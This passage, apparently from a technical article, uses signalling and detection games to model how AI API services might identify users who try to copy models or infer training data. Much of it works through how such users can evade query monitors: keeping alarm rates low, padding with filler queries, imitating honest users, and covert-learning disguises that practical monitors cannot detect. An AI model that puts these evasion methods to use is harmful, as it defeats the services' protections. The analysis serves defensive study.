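| 3% | +0.405 | −0.0103 | 0.00222 | 2,070 |
| 2.5% | +0.223 | −0.0051 | 0.00059 | 7,800 |

These figures hold only if the service knows the new rate. If the user's rate drops to 3% while the service still assumes 10%, the average step is 0.03 × 1.609 − 0.97 × 0.0852 = −0.034, so the malicious user tends to look more honest as queries accumulate. The same happens at any rate below about 5%.

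However, a cautious copier must pay for more answers it doesn't want. Suppose the queries it wants set off alarms 10% of the time and ordinary filler does so 2% of the time. At an overall rate of 3%, only one query in eight is wanted. The copier collects about 260 wanted answers before reaching even odds, instead of 55, but also pays for some 1,800 others. At 2.5%, it collects about 490 wanted answers and pays for 7,300 others. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% therefore takes nearly four times as many queries and yields less than twice as many wanted answers.

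The service may also need to act before the odds reach even. The cutoff of π = 0.8 corresponds to *L* = −1.386, which a malicious user with the 10% rate reaches after about 38 queries on average. A user of either type can reach it in two queries if both raise alarms, which takes π to 0.798.

A service that watches indefinitely has to allow for honest users whose queries look malicious by chance at some point. If the rates are right, at most one honest user in 99 will ever reach even odds of being malicious. But there are 99 honest users for each malicious one, so a service that blocks at even odds could still block about as many honest users as malicious ones.

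Assuming that alarms are independent across queries favors the monitor. A false-alarm rate of 2% might mean that every honest user occasionally sets off an alarm, or that one honest user in 50 does work that sets one off every time. In the second case, after three queries the service would judge those users more likely to be malicious than honest, and more queries would only make it more confident in that mistake. There would be nearly two such users for every malicious one.

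### Attackers who know the test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test turns this kind of running total into a decision rule. The service sets an upper and a lower limit for *L*. It blocks a user whose total reaches the upper limit, clears a user whose total reaches the lower one, and keeps watching anybody in between. *A Network Security Classification Game* (Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio, 2012) studies the case where the attacker can respond to such a rule.

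Their defender must tell spies from spammers. Spammers mostly attack a mail server and hit the file server only 10% of the time, by accident. Spies want the file server but can attack the mail server to disguise themselves. Each spy chooses how often to hit the file server and keeps to that rate. For an API monitor, the spammer corresponds to an honest user, whose habits do not change in response to the monitor, and a file-server hit corresponds to an alarm.

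In one version of the game, the defender decides in advance how many attacks to observe and then counts the file-server hits. Suppose 1% of attackers are spies. If the defender expects spies to hit the file server less than about 37.5% of the time, telling the types apart takes too long to be worthwhile. The defender therefore treats everyone as a spammer, and the spy's best reply is to hit the file server every time. If the defender expects a rate of 37.5%, observing 17 attacks becomes worthwhile, and the spy's best reply drops to about 27%. The defender's expectation is never right, so there is no equilibrium without randomising.

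When 10% of attackers are spies, the defender watches for longer, which can backfire. Over a range of expectations, the spy does best by attacking the file server at full rate throughout, because what it steals while the defender is watching is worth more than escaping detection.

In the other version, the defender can stop after any attack. Bao and colleagues prove that the defender's best reply to any fixed attack rate is then a form of Wald's sequential test. The spy's replies change more smoothly, and the game usually has an equilibrium. When 1% of attackers are spies, a spy hits the file server 24.4% of the time. The defender clears an attacker when the probability that the attacker is a spy falls to 0.7%, and declares the attacker a spy when it rises to 77.3%. When 10% are spies, the limits are 3.2% and 69.8%, and the spy's rate drops to 14.6% because spies have to be more careful when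 the defender already suspects that there are many of them.

These are numerical results, and Bao and colleagues found exceptions in both versions. They have a good argument for the constant attack rate, since independent hits at a constant rate produce the least evidence on average of any way of making a given average number of file-server hits. The assumption that a verdict is final is harder to accept, because a real service would keep watching. Under that assumption, when 1% of attackers are spies, the lower limit is so close to the starting point that two or three mail-server hits clear a newcomer, who can then attack forever.

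### Why the threshold may need to be random

A defender can also deal with an attacker who knows the rule by making the rule unpredictable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, models an attacker who chooses among patterns of behaviour that bring different rewards. Honest users follow a fixed distribution over the same patterns. The attacker keeps the reward even if detected, but then also incurs a penalty, and the defender gains the same amount. A false alarm also causes the defender a loss.

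An invented example with three daily query volumes illustrates the result. One user in ten is malicious, the penalty is 4, and a false alarm reduces the service's payoff by 2.

| Daily volume | Honest users | Reward to a malicious user | Malicious users in equilibrium | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Medium | 15% | 3 | 67.5% | 50% |
| High | 5% | 4 | 22.5% | 75% |

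A fixed threshold is not an equilibrium. If the service always flagged medium and high volumes, every malicious user would choose a low volume. The service would then be flagging only honest customers and would want to stop, and malicious users would return to higher volumes. In equilibrium, the service flags medium and high volumes half the time, only high volumes a quarter of the time, and nothing the remaining quarter. A malicious user then gets an expected payoff of 1 from every volume.

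Malicious users copy honest ones, but only where the rewards are high. Both groups choose medium volume three times as often as high volume, so π is two thirds at both volumes, the value at which the service is indifferent between flagging a user and leaving them alone. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that this proportional copying occurs at every pattern that the defender flags sometimes but not always. They also prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward. A service should therefore rank behaviour by how much a malicious user gains from copying it, which may be quite different from how unusual it is.

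Whether an attacker keeps the reward after detection depends on the service. A copier keeps the answers it collected before a weekly review, but gets nothing from a query that the service blocks before answering. For that reason, Dritsoula and colleagues give spam filtering as an example their model doesn't cover. They also assume that both sides know all the payoffs and the distribution of honest users' behaviour, but no service has a complete list of what its honest customers might do next month.

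### Honest users who look like a campaign

Many defences are based on the assumption that a copier's queries look unusual. *MISLEADER* (2025) calls this assumption increasingly unreliable, because modern models train on such varied data and attackers often work with few queries, and proposes a defence that does not need it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on detection rates for a broad class of defences that track queries over time, and analyses the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

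In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) measured how much honest users' habits interfere with detection. Khilar inserted 50 copying accounts into real chatbot traffic, each as active as a typical account that week. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of them. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught campaigns built from standard training datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the copying accounts also sent natural text, the best detector caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, while two related detectors caught none.

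Copying accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in these tests, whereas fifty among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The false-alarm rate was also hard to predict. As ordinary traffic changed, thresholds set on early weeks to produce false alarms 1% of the time produced them in 12% of later weeks.

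Honest groups could also look just like copiers. When Khilar had a few accounts run a standard mathematics test on the model, as a customer comparing products might, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying. The monitor detected several accounts turning to the same subject at once, which can happen for reasons other than copying.

Khilar proves a limit on any monitor in this position. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears with probability *r* in a given week, a monitor with false-alarm rate α can catch the campaign with probability at most α/*r*. For example, if such a group appears one week in ten and the service tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor will catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. Campaigns that pass on real users' requests may be impossible to detect from queries alone.

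If malicious queries still differ from ordinary ones, the service can detect the difference more easily the longer it watches, as in the 3% example. Khilar derives a square-root law for whole campaigns, in which the number of extra useful queries that can go undetected grows only with the square root of the total number of queries. In one calculation from the chat data, a campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks could add about 51 useful queries to the roughly 290 found in the same amount of ordinary traffic. This bound assumes that the monitor knows which accounts to watch, which is a strong assumption. Hiding also reduced the copiers' gains in the experiments, where campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small trained copy at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did.

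### Can a copier hide from every practical monitor?

All these calculations assume that the service can compute any difference between two patterns of queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that for certain models it cannot. The paper covers defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches malicious clients and prevents them from copying the model.

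The theorem concerns models that can be written as a decision tree of moderate size, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer. If a well-known cryptographic assumption holds, no defence that runs in a practical amount of time can be sound for all such models and also meet even a basic form of completeness.

The assumption is that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is very hard. A solver has to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver sees many random strings, each labelled by whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. No fast method is known for solving this, though it would be easy if all the labels were correct.

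The technique behind the theorem comes from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). The copier combines each query it wants to ask with random-looking noise, and only the copier has the secret needed to interpret the answers. A monitor that could tell these queries from random ones could also solve the hard problem. The two kinds of query do differ statistically, as the alarm rates of 2% and 3% did, but here a practical monitor cannot detect the difference by waiting for more queries.

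The result is narrow. In Canetti and Karchmer's method for decision trees, the disguised queries look like uniformly random bit strings. Karchmer extends the approach to some other distributions in which each bit varies independently, but only for much simpler models that depend on a few of the bits. Chatbot customers write in sentences, so a monitor could reject random strings without affecting any customers. The theorem is more worrying for a service that accepts rows of yes-or-no data, though real records are rarely random there either. Nobody has proved a corresponding theorem for language models.

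The theory also defines efficiency loosely. An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows as some fixed power of the size of the problem, so an efficient attack could still need far more queries than a copier could practically make. A cap on queries may therefore stop an attack that no efficient analysis of the queries could detect.

Canetti and Karchmer point out that this kind of disguise is meaningful only when a model is hard to learn from random examples. If random examples are enough, a copier can send the queries an honest user might send and train on the answers. If they are not, a sound and complete defence would give provable security, as Karchmer shows. Decision trees are a problem because they appear hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries, which can be made to look random.

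A service can also alter its answers. Canetti and Karchmer describe versions of their method in which a copier with some trustworthy examples either notices the alterations and gives up or still learns a good model. The service could make such a copier give up, but probably could not fool it into accepting a bad copy.

The theorem does not apply to evidence from outside the queries, such as payment details or network addresses that link accounts. Such evidence can also make the queries more informative. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts already identified, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although Khilar gave it the size of the campaign and set the threshold with hindsight.

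## What does a user's decision to continue or stop reveal over time?

A careful copier can make every query look ordinary, but only at a daily cost. In the one-period game, this cost never drove out all the malicious users. Over many periods, the service can also see whether an account stays when staying becomes less worthwhile. A retailer whose business depends on the service will tolerate a price rise or a month of slow answers, but a copier waiting for a chance to harvest may decide to leave, which makes each remaining account a little more likely to be honest.

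Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, work out how much a decision to continue or stop reveals about a player's type. Their examples are companies and online sellers, such as an oil company that pays for green projects to look responsible. The company is either a "strong" type that would pay for them anyway or a "weak" type that is pretending. They do not discuss APIs, so treating the strong type as an honest user and the weak type as a malicious one is an adaptation of their model, and it holds only as far as their assumptions fit API users.

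### Staying when it is costly

At the start of each period, everyone observes the stakes, a number *x*. On an API, stakes might be high when the service is cheap and well ahead of its rivals, and low when a rival has just released a comparable model for free. The stakes don't depend on the user's type, and in the basic model they are drawn anew each period from the same distribution.

After seeing *x*, the user either continues or leaves the service for good. Honest users always continue. A malicious user who continues gets a payoff *u*(*x*, π), which rises with the stakes and with the user's reputation, and one who leaves gets 0. Future payoffs are discounted by a factor δ < 1 per period. The service makes no decisions in this version, and π enters the user's payoff directly to represent the better treatment that trusted users receive.

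Let *R* be the probability that a malicious user leaves this period. Since every honest user stays, the new reputation of a user who continues has the same form as in the one-period game, with 1 − *R* as the share of malicious users who stay:

π′ = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − *R*)).

Only malicious users ever leave, so when a user leaves, π, the service's estimate of the probability that the user is benign, falls to 0. When a user stays, the service updates π to π′. If no malicious users leave, π′ equals π and the service learns nothing from the user staying. If all malicious users leave, π′ is 1 because any user who stays must be benign.

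The more malicious users the service expects to leave, the more it trusts those who stay, which increases the reward for staying.

### High, moderate and low stakes

Gryglewicz and Kolb show that a malicious user's behaviour depends on a threshold *L*(π), which falls as the user's reputation π rises. If the stakes are at or above *L*(π), every malicious user continues, so the service learns nothing from the decision. If the stakes are below *L*(1), even a perfect reputation would not make continuing worthwhile. Every malicious user then leaves, so anyone who stays must be honest.

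Between those levels, malicious users must randomise, for the same reason as in the one-period game at a prior of 0.6. If the service expected them all to leave, staying would earn a perfect reputation, which is worth having at these stakes. If it expected them all to stay, staying would not improve their reputation, and they would rather leave. They therefore leave with the probability that raises the reputation of those who stay to π′, where *L*(π′) = *x* and staying and leaving are equally good.

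Unlike in the one-period game, the service does not also have to randomise, because the change in belief is enough to keep malicious users indifferent.

This is essentially the model's only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even without refinements such as the intuitive criterion or D1. Honest users continue whatever happens, so continuing is never unexpected, and leaving ends the game. The service therefore never has to respond to unexpected behaviour, which it could treat with arbitrary suspicion.

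### A worked example

Gryglewicz and Kolb illustrate the equilibrium with *u* = 5*x* + π − *c*, where *c* is the cost of signalling for one period. The discount factor is 0.95, and the stakes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so low values are common and very high ones are rare.

To find the threshold, take a malicious user who is indifferent at stakes *m* and call their reputation after staying π\*. They take a loss now, in the hope of better periods until the stakes next fall below *m*. The chance that the next period's stakes are at least *m* is *e*^(−*m*), and the average payoff in such periods is 5(*m* + 1) + π\* − *c*. Adding up all the periods until the stakes fall below *m*, indifference requires

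5*m* + π\* − *c* + 0.95*e*^(−*m*)(5*m* + 5 + π\* − *c*) / (1 − 0.95*e*^(−*m*)) = 0,

which simplifies to

π\*(*m*) = *c* − 5(*m* + 0.95*e*^(−*m*)).

Let *c* be 5.5 and the prior 0.5. The threshold *L*(0.5) is then about 0.29, and the stakes exceed it in three periods out of four. In those periods nobody leaves. If the stakes fall to 0.1, the formula gives π\* = 0.70. To lift the belief from 0.5 to 0.70, malicious users must leave with a probability of

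*R* = (0.70 − 0.5) / (0.70 × 0.5), or about 0.58.

Out of 50 honest and 50 malicious users, all the honest users continue, while about 29 malicious users stop and 21 continue. About 70% of the remaining 71 users are therefore honest. A malicious user who continues loses about 4.30 in this period and expects future gains worth the same amount.

The table follows four periods with invented stakes. It also includes a cost of 5.8, the other value that Gryglewicz and Kolb use.

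| Period | Stakes | Malicious users who leave, *c* = 5.5 | π after staying, *c* = 5.5 | Malicious users who leave, *c* = 5.8 | π after staying, *c* = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 58% | 0.70 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.70 | None remain | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.73 | None remain | 1 |

In the third period, with *c* = 5.5, a malicious user with a reputation of 0.5 would have left 36% of the time. Those who stayed through the second period have a reputation of 0.70 and would now lose too much by leaving. Gryglewicz and Kolb remark that an observer might mistake this for the sunk-cost fallacy, since users stay because they stayed before.

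Reputation therefore depends only on the prior and on the lowest stakes so far. A user can add a lot to it by staying through a single month when staying made little sense, but adds nothing through three years of quiet use in good conditions. By this reasoning, the age of an account is not in itself evidence of honesty.

### Why the service may never find out

With *c* = 5.5, reputation never rises above 0.75, because stakes cannot fall below zero and π\*(0) = 5.5 − 4.75 = 0.75. A malicious user with that reputation loses 4.75 in a period with zero stakes, but expects to earn an average of 0.25 in every later period, which is worth 0.25 × 0.95/0.05 = 4.75 today. A malicious user with a reputation above 0.75 therefore continues even when the stakes are zero.

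With a prior of 0.5, two thirds of malicious users eventually leave and one third stay forever. Honest users therefore can't fully prove that they are honest, however long they stay. The service's belief that a user is honest also never reaches the 0.8 cutoff it required in earlier examples before giving full answers.

With *c* = 5.8, a malicious user would leave in a period of zero stakes even with a perfect reputation. All malicious users leave when the stakes fall below about 0.103, which happens in about one period in ten. The service eventually exposes every malicious user, and fewer than 1% last for 50 periods. The threshold is *c* = 5.75, so a cost increase of about 5% can take the service from never identifying a third of its malicious users to identifying all of them.

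The prior also matters. If *c* is 5.5 and 95% of users are honest, reputation starts above the ceiling, so no malicious user ever leaves and π stays at 0.95. A service with few malicious users, which is probably the usual case, may therefore learn nothing from users' decisions to continue.

Rewarding reputation means fewer malicious users leave. Suppose the service treats trusted accounts better, so that a perfect reputation is worth 1.25 per period instead of 1. With *c* = 5.5 and a prior of 0.5, the ceiling falls to 0.6, and only a third of malicious users ever leave. Gryglewicz and Kolb similarly conclude that if customers come to care more about green projects, a larger share of the oil companies that continue those projects in the long run will be opportunists.

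A user's decision to stay reveals more when hardship tends to persist, because malicious users are less willing to sit it out. In an extension of the model, the stakes have a one-half probability of carrying over unchanged into the next period. Staying at stakes of 0.1 then raises the belief that the user is legitimate from 0.5 to 0.91, compared with 0.70 without carry-over, because about 90% of malicious users give up.

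Temptation can also be strongest when there is most to gain. Gryglewicz and Kolb describe an online seller who may take a buyer's money and send nothing. The largest orders tempt that seller most, so only delivering on an order of record size builds reputation. This version suits a copier who stops by openly attacking. When a service releases a much better model, open harvesting yields more, so restraint in that week is stronger evidence than restraint through a price rise. A service has to know which conditions make stopping most tempting before it can interpret a decision to stay.

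### When the service chooses its moment

A real service also acts on its beliefs about a user. *Strategic Pricing in Volatile Markets* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2023) adds a second player who acts on beliefs in this way. In the paper's setting, an established firm has either low or high costs, and a rival is considering entering the market. A high-cost firm keeps its prices low to look efficient and deter the rival. If it raises them, it reveals its high costs but stays in business.

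In an API version, the established firm is the user, and the rival's entry is the service's decision to block. Stopping here means an open attack, after which the malicious user keeps the account until the service acts. (A later model adapts this game to users who ask a machine-learning service to explain its answers.)

The stakes *X* now measure how much the account's activity is worth to both sides. They rise and fall by random percentages, following geometric Brownian motion. A malicious user earns the most per unit of *X* by attacking openly, less by mimicking an honest user, and least after being blocked. Blocking has a fixed cost. The service gains an amount proportional to *X* if the blocked user is malicious and nothing if the user is honest.

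The equilibrium has two thresholds. The service blocks when *X* rises to *U*(π), because only then is the expected gain worth the fixed cost. *U* rises with reputation, since blocking a user who is probably honest is worthwhile only when the stakes are high. The malicious user considers an open attack when *X* falls to *L*(π), because a block is then unlikely to come soon and mimicry gains the user little. *L* falls with reputation, since a user has more reason to protect a reputation that would delay a block for longer.

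Between the two thresholds, both types behave alike and π does not change. At *L*(π), malicious users cannot all attack with certainty, because an account that waited one more instant would then look honest. A few attack, and the reputation of the remaining accounts rises slightly, which lowers their threshold to match the lower stakes. As *X* falls, the surviving accounts move along the curve *L* without crossing it, so mathematicians call it a reflecting boundary. If *X* recovers, the accounts keep the reputation they gained.

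In a hypothetical example, the discount rate is 4%, and *X* has no trend and a volatility of 20%. Blocking costs 25 and then saves *X* per period if the user is malicious. The malicious user earns 3*X* by attacking, 2*X* by mimicking and nothing after a block. Blocking a user known to be malicious breaks even at *X* = 1, but the service waits until *X* reaches 2 because *X* may fall after it has paid to block. A service that expected to learn nothing more about the user would block when *X* reached 2/(1 − π), which is 4 when π is 0.5 and 10 when π is 0.8.

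In equilibrium *U* is higher still, because waiting may also bring information. The malicious user's threshold is therefore at least 0.44, but below 0.67 when π is 0.5 and below 0.51 when π is 0.8. An account that attacks at 0.5 can thus keep attacking openly until the stakes quadruple.

That result depends on the fixed cost, and a service that can easily suspend an account has little reason to wait so long. The model also assumes that the service's payoff before a block is the same whether the malicious user is mimicking legitimate users or attacking, although an open attack would normally harm the service more.

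The lowest point in an account's history also matters. Accounts that continue after a slump have a better reputation, so the service lets the stakes climb higher before blocking any of them. Gryglewicz and Kolb cite research on airlines by Jaske and Watkins that fits this path dependence. Established airlines charged higher prices on routes where demand had at some point fallen further, as they would if the pretenders among them had given up.

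### Why a trial period unravels

An earlier example separated the types by keeping users under a low cap for several days. This works only if the service ignores what it learns on the first day.

If only honest users begin the trial, beginning it already identifies them, and the service has no reason to make them wait until day two. But then a malicious user who copies them has to endure only one day, losing 0.5 to gain 3. Malicious users will therefore begin the trial too, and beginning it will no longer distinguish the two types.

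In *Only Time Will Tell*, Starkov (2022) models a user who acts repeatedly, in periods so short that no single action can lower the user's payoff much. He proves that, with two types, a malicious user does with positive probability anything that an honest user does with positive probability in equilibrium. The service can therefore learn for certain from behaviour that a user is malicious, but never that a user is honest. A malicious user who stops imitating an honest one takes the action with the highest immediate payoff, and must be indifferent between doing so and continuing to imitate.

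Any signalling that affects payoffs must then work by attrition. All users behave the same way, except that a few malicious ones leave over time, so the service gradually becomes more confident that those who remain are honest. Both of Gryglewicz and Kolb's models have this form, except in the low-stakes region of their 2022 model. There, staying for one period proves that a user is honest, because a period is long enough for staying to hurt a malicious user.

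The theorem requires that the user's payoff rise with reputation and that outside evidence never reveal the user's type with certainty. The service cares only about its current payoff, which Starkov describes as a simplification. The proof uses only the malicious user's incentives, so honest users need not think about what they are signalling.

The most debatable assumption, which economists call "never dissuaded once convinced", is that once the service has ruled out a type, it never considers that type possible again, whatever it sees later. Without this assumption, other economists have found equilibria with immediate and complete separation, because the threat of losing a good reputation keeps every type from deviating. Starkov accepts that such threats make sense when a type can change and needs constant checking. API accounts do change hands, as with the stolen key that an attacker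 used for three weeks. A service that requires users to keep earning its trust may therefore be able to separate the types when a service with a one-off trial cannot.

The theorem also allows complete pooling, in which no attrition occurs. When attrition does occur, several speeds may be possible. With more than two types, Starkov needs a single-crossing condition on whole streams of future payoffs, and even then the service learns only about the lowest type. How long users continue might slowly distinguish copiers from everyone else, but it would not distinguish a retailer from a researcher who sends queries in bulk.

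### What a service that can block learns

A service that can end its relationship with a user at any time may still learn very little about the user's type, however long it watches. Ekmekci and Maestri (2020) show why in *Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions*. Their "contracting game" has a principal who can stop the game for good and an agent who wants it to continue. The agent is either a committed type who always behaves well or a normal type who acts in its own interest. Both players look far ahead, and the principal sees only noisy signals of the agent's actions.

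In one numerical example, the normal agent earns 1 per period by slacking and 0 by imitating the committed type. If the principal stops, the normal agent does as badly as if it lost 1 in every later period. The principal prefers to stop when the chance that the agent is committed is below one third. If the chance starts below one third, the principal stops almost at once. If it starts above, the normal agent imitates the committed type for so long that, when both players are very patient, their payoffs are the same as if the imitation never ended. The principal does not benefit from being able to wait and watch in either case.

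The principal eventually learns something about the agent's type. If it were certain that a normal agent was imitating a committed one, it would dismiss every bad signal as noise, and the agent could then slack off safely. The imitation therefore cannot be perfect, and the principal eventually stops every normal agent, along with some committed ones. As the players become more patient, the principal's belief that a surviving agent is committed ends up either at 1 or at the cutoff where the principal stops.

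Suppose the cutoff is 0.8 and the prior is 0.95. The service's belief that a user is honest must end at 0.8 or 1 and average 0.95, so it ends at 0.8 for a quarter of all users. Out of 100 users, the service eventually blocks all 5 malicious users and 20 honest ones. It gains nothing from these blocks, because at the cutoff it is indifferent between blocking a user and continuing to serve them. The blocks also come so late that they barely affect anyone's discounted payoff.

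In the opposite case, which Ekmekci and Maestri call a screening game, the irreversible step is a reward, such as a permanent job. In their example, the employer wants to promote a worker only if the probability that the worker is skilled is at least two thirds. If half the workers are skilled, the employer eventually promotes all the skilled workers and half of the unskilled ones. A service that granted trusted status it could never withdraw would face a similar problem.

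*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models imitation from moment to moment. An investor watches a start-up's noisy performance figures, which a bad start-up can inflate at a cost, and occasionally has a chance to pull out. A bad start-up that cares little about the future never inflates the figures. For the parameters plotted in the paper, with two chances to leave per unit of time, this applies to a start-up that values a payoff one unit of time from now at less than about 23% of the same payoff today.

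A more patient start-up inflates its figures only when its reputation is middling, because it feels safe when its reputation is better and has given up when it is worse. In the plotted example, it inflates them when the probability that it is good is between about 0.37 and 0.81. The effort peaks at about 0.44, the point where the investor switches from staying to leaving, so impressive figures can come just before the investor leaves.

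If malicious API users behave in the same way, their most suspected accounts may send the most innocent traffic, while their highly trusted accounts take less care to hide misuse. A service that relaxes its monitoring of trusted accounts would then be watching less closely when misuse is easier to detect.

Better monitoring may not solve this. Pawlick and colleagues found that a better lie detector never left the receiver worse off in the one-shot game. Here, however, a clearer signal makes the bad type put more effort into imitating the good type. If the investor has frequent chances to leave and the noise shrinks towards zero, the investor ends up no better off than with no information. The investor does better with moderate noise than with either extreme, and a delay before the investor can act sometimes helps because it weakens the bad type's motive to inflate the signal. As both sides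 become very patient, the signals again give the investor no useful information.

Still, failing to learn the other side's type does less harm to an API service than to an investor. The investor cares only about the start-up's type, so the start-up's inflated figures are worthless to them. A copier who has to behave like a retailer nearly all the time can do little copying. In Ekmekci and Maestri's example, the principal earns as much from a normal agent who imitates well as from a committed one. Whether the same is true of a service depends on how much a copier can extract from queries that look ordinary.

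### News that the user cannot influence

Imitating another type is less valuable if the player's true type will be revealed anyway. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, study this in the classic setting of a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each period. The chain can fight an entrant at a cost *x* or give in for a payoff of 0, and it earns *v* whenever a competitor stays out. A "tough" chain always fights. In the original 1982 models, even a tiny chance that the chain was tough let a normal chain deter every competitor through most of a long game, because it would fight to look tough.

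Dilmé and Kolb add a public signal about the chain's type at the end of every period. The chain cannot influence this signal, which tends to wear away any reputation a normal chain builds by fighting. They prove that there is a highest cost of fighting at which a normal chain can still deter everyone in the early periods of a very long game. Above this limit, a chain with a poor enough reputation faces entry from the start. A more patient chain values permanent deterrence more, but the limit stays finite at any level of patience because the signals will eventually expose the chain.

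For a very patient chain, the limit is *v* times one less than the average number of periods that the news takes to undo a reputation. That time is roughly

−ln(φ) / *D*,

plus a correction because the last piece of news usually overshoots. Here φ is the belief above which a competitor stays out in the final period. *D* is the average amount by which one period's news shifts the log-odds against a normal chain, the same quantity as the average step per query when a monitor adds up alarms.

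On an API, the tough chain is an honest user, staying out is leaving the account alone, and fighting is showing restraint, at a loss, when the service challenges the user. With a cutoff of 0.8, −ln(0.8) is 0.223. If a malicious user loses as much per period from restraint as it gains from being left alone, news with a *D* of about 0.11 or less will not spoil the strategy for a very patient user, but much stronger news will. The service must get that news from something the user does not control, such as a report from another company or a payment card that turns out to be stolen, and not from query patterns, which the user chooses.

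### Honest users leave too

Gryglewicz and Kolb assume in both models that the good type never stops. This assumption keeps their mathematics manageable, but it is false of customers. Retailers who aren't copiers also stop, because they go out of business, finish projects or switch to cheaper suppliers.

Suppose that 5% of users are malicious, and that 20% of the malicious users leave the service in some period. The table shows what the service should conclude for three hypothetical rates at which honest users leave.

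| Honest users who leave | Probability that a user who left was malicious | π for users who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.960 |
| 5% | 17% | 0.958 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.943 |

If honest users never left, a departure would prove malice. If 5% of them leave each period, a departure raises the probability of malice only from 5% to about 17%, because honest users are so much more common, as with the monitor's alarms. Honest departures hardly change the conclusion about users who stay. After ten periods, π for a surviving account is 0.991, compared with 0.994 if honest users never left, although by then 40% of the honest users have gone.

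A service should worry most about the last row. If it raises prices to drive out copiers, and honest customers are more sensitive to prices than a well-funded laboratory, then staying suggests that a user is malicious, and π falls. In Gryglewicz and Kolb's 2022 model, the reputation of a user who continues can never fall. Here it can fall as soon as honest users leave faster than malicious ones, even in ordinary periods when a few honest users leave and every malicious user stays.

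Users may also leave at the same time for reasons that have little to do with their type. Cao and Palczewski (2026), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Exit Games with Singular Belief Dynamics*, model two competing firms in a market with fluctuating profits, where each firm privately knows what it would gain by leaving. Earlier work had assumed that a firm left alone in the market would always want to stay. When Cao and Palczewski drop that assumption, firms with different private values may leave at the same moment, which can empty the market. Neither firm is judging the other's honesty, but a wave of customers who cancel after an outage could similarly include both legitimate and malicious users.

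An open attack is much stronger evidence of malice than a departure, because honest users have many reasons to leave and very few to harvest answers in bulk. If 20% of malicious users attack openly in a period and 0.1% of honest users do something that looks the same, a user who behaves this way has a 91% probability of being malicious. If 1% of honest users do, the probability falls to 51%.

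## How has the game been modelled for a machine-learning service?

An attacker who wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on a certain patient's record must decide how long to behave like an ordinary user. Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2022) model that decision as a signalling game in *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models*. In *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks*, Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2024) apply the game to attacks of this kind, known as membership inference, and simulate it on five datasets. The game's structure closely follows Gryglewicz and Kolb's pricing game, in which a high-cost firm imitates a low-cost one for a time and then stops.

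### How an explanation can reveal training data

The service in this game returns a prediction and an explanation, which is a list of numbers showing how strongly each feature of the input influenced the prediction. *DeepLeak* (2026), a paper on protecting such explanations, names medical diagnosis, credit scoring and cybersecurity as fields needing explanations. It also cites several studies in which explanations revealed whether a particular record was in the model's training data.

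The leak occurs because a model's predictions are usually more confident for records in its training data. Small changes to such a record barely affect the prediction, so the numbers in the explanation tend to be small and close together. Kumari and colleagues measure their spread by adding up the squared differences from the average, and call the result the variance. An explanation of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has a variance of 0.02, while one of 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.2 has a variance of 1.46. An attacker using a cutoff of 0.5 would guess that the record behind the first explanation was in the training set and the record behind the second was not.

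An attacker who knew the training set could easily find the best cutoff. Kumari and colleagues suppose that an outsider finds it by querying repeatedly and tracking the variance.

### Moves and payoffs

As the user sends queries, the variance *v* of the explanations follows geometric Brownian motion:

d*v* = μ*v* d*t* + σ*v* d*W*.

The average growth rate is μ, the volatility is σ, and d*W* is a random shock. Kumari and colleagues expect the variance to drift upwards during an attack. They assume that the attacker's queries produce this pattern and do not model how the attacker chooses them. A malicious user decides only when to stop, which in this game means attacking.

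The two papers model mimicry differently. In the 2022 version, honest users never send suspicious queries, and a malicious user switches to a much larger set of queries, including suspicious ones, when attacking. In the 2024 version, an honest user may send the same queries as a malicious one, and only their purposes differ.

The service adds noise to each explanation, adding less when it trusts the user more, and it can block the user at any time. The payoffs are as follows, with some of the papers' symbols simplified.

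| Event | User's payoff | Service's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user mimics an honest one | *Pv* | *sv* |
| Malicious user attacks and succeeds | (*M* + *g*)*v* − *d* | −*g* |
| Service blocks a malicious user | −*k* | *kv* |
| Honest user sends queries | *Pv* | *sv* |
| Service blocks an honest user | *Pv* | *sv* |

*P* is the value of explanations to a user, and *s* is the value to the service of serving a user. An attacker gains information worth *M* per unit of variance, plus *g* if the attack succeeds, and loses *d* by dropping the disguise. Kumari and colleagues assume that *k* is greater than *s*, so that the service benefits from catching an attacker. They also assume that an attacker gains more from attacking than from mimicry only if the attack succeeds.

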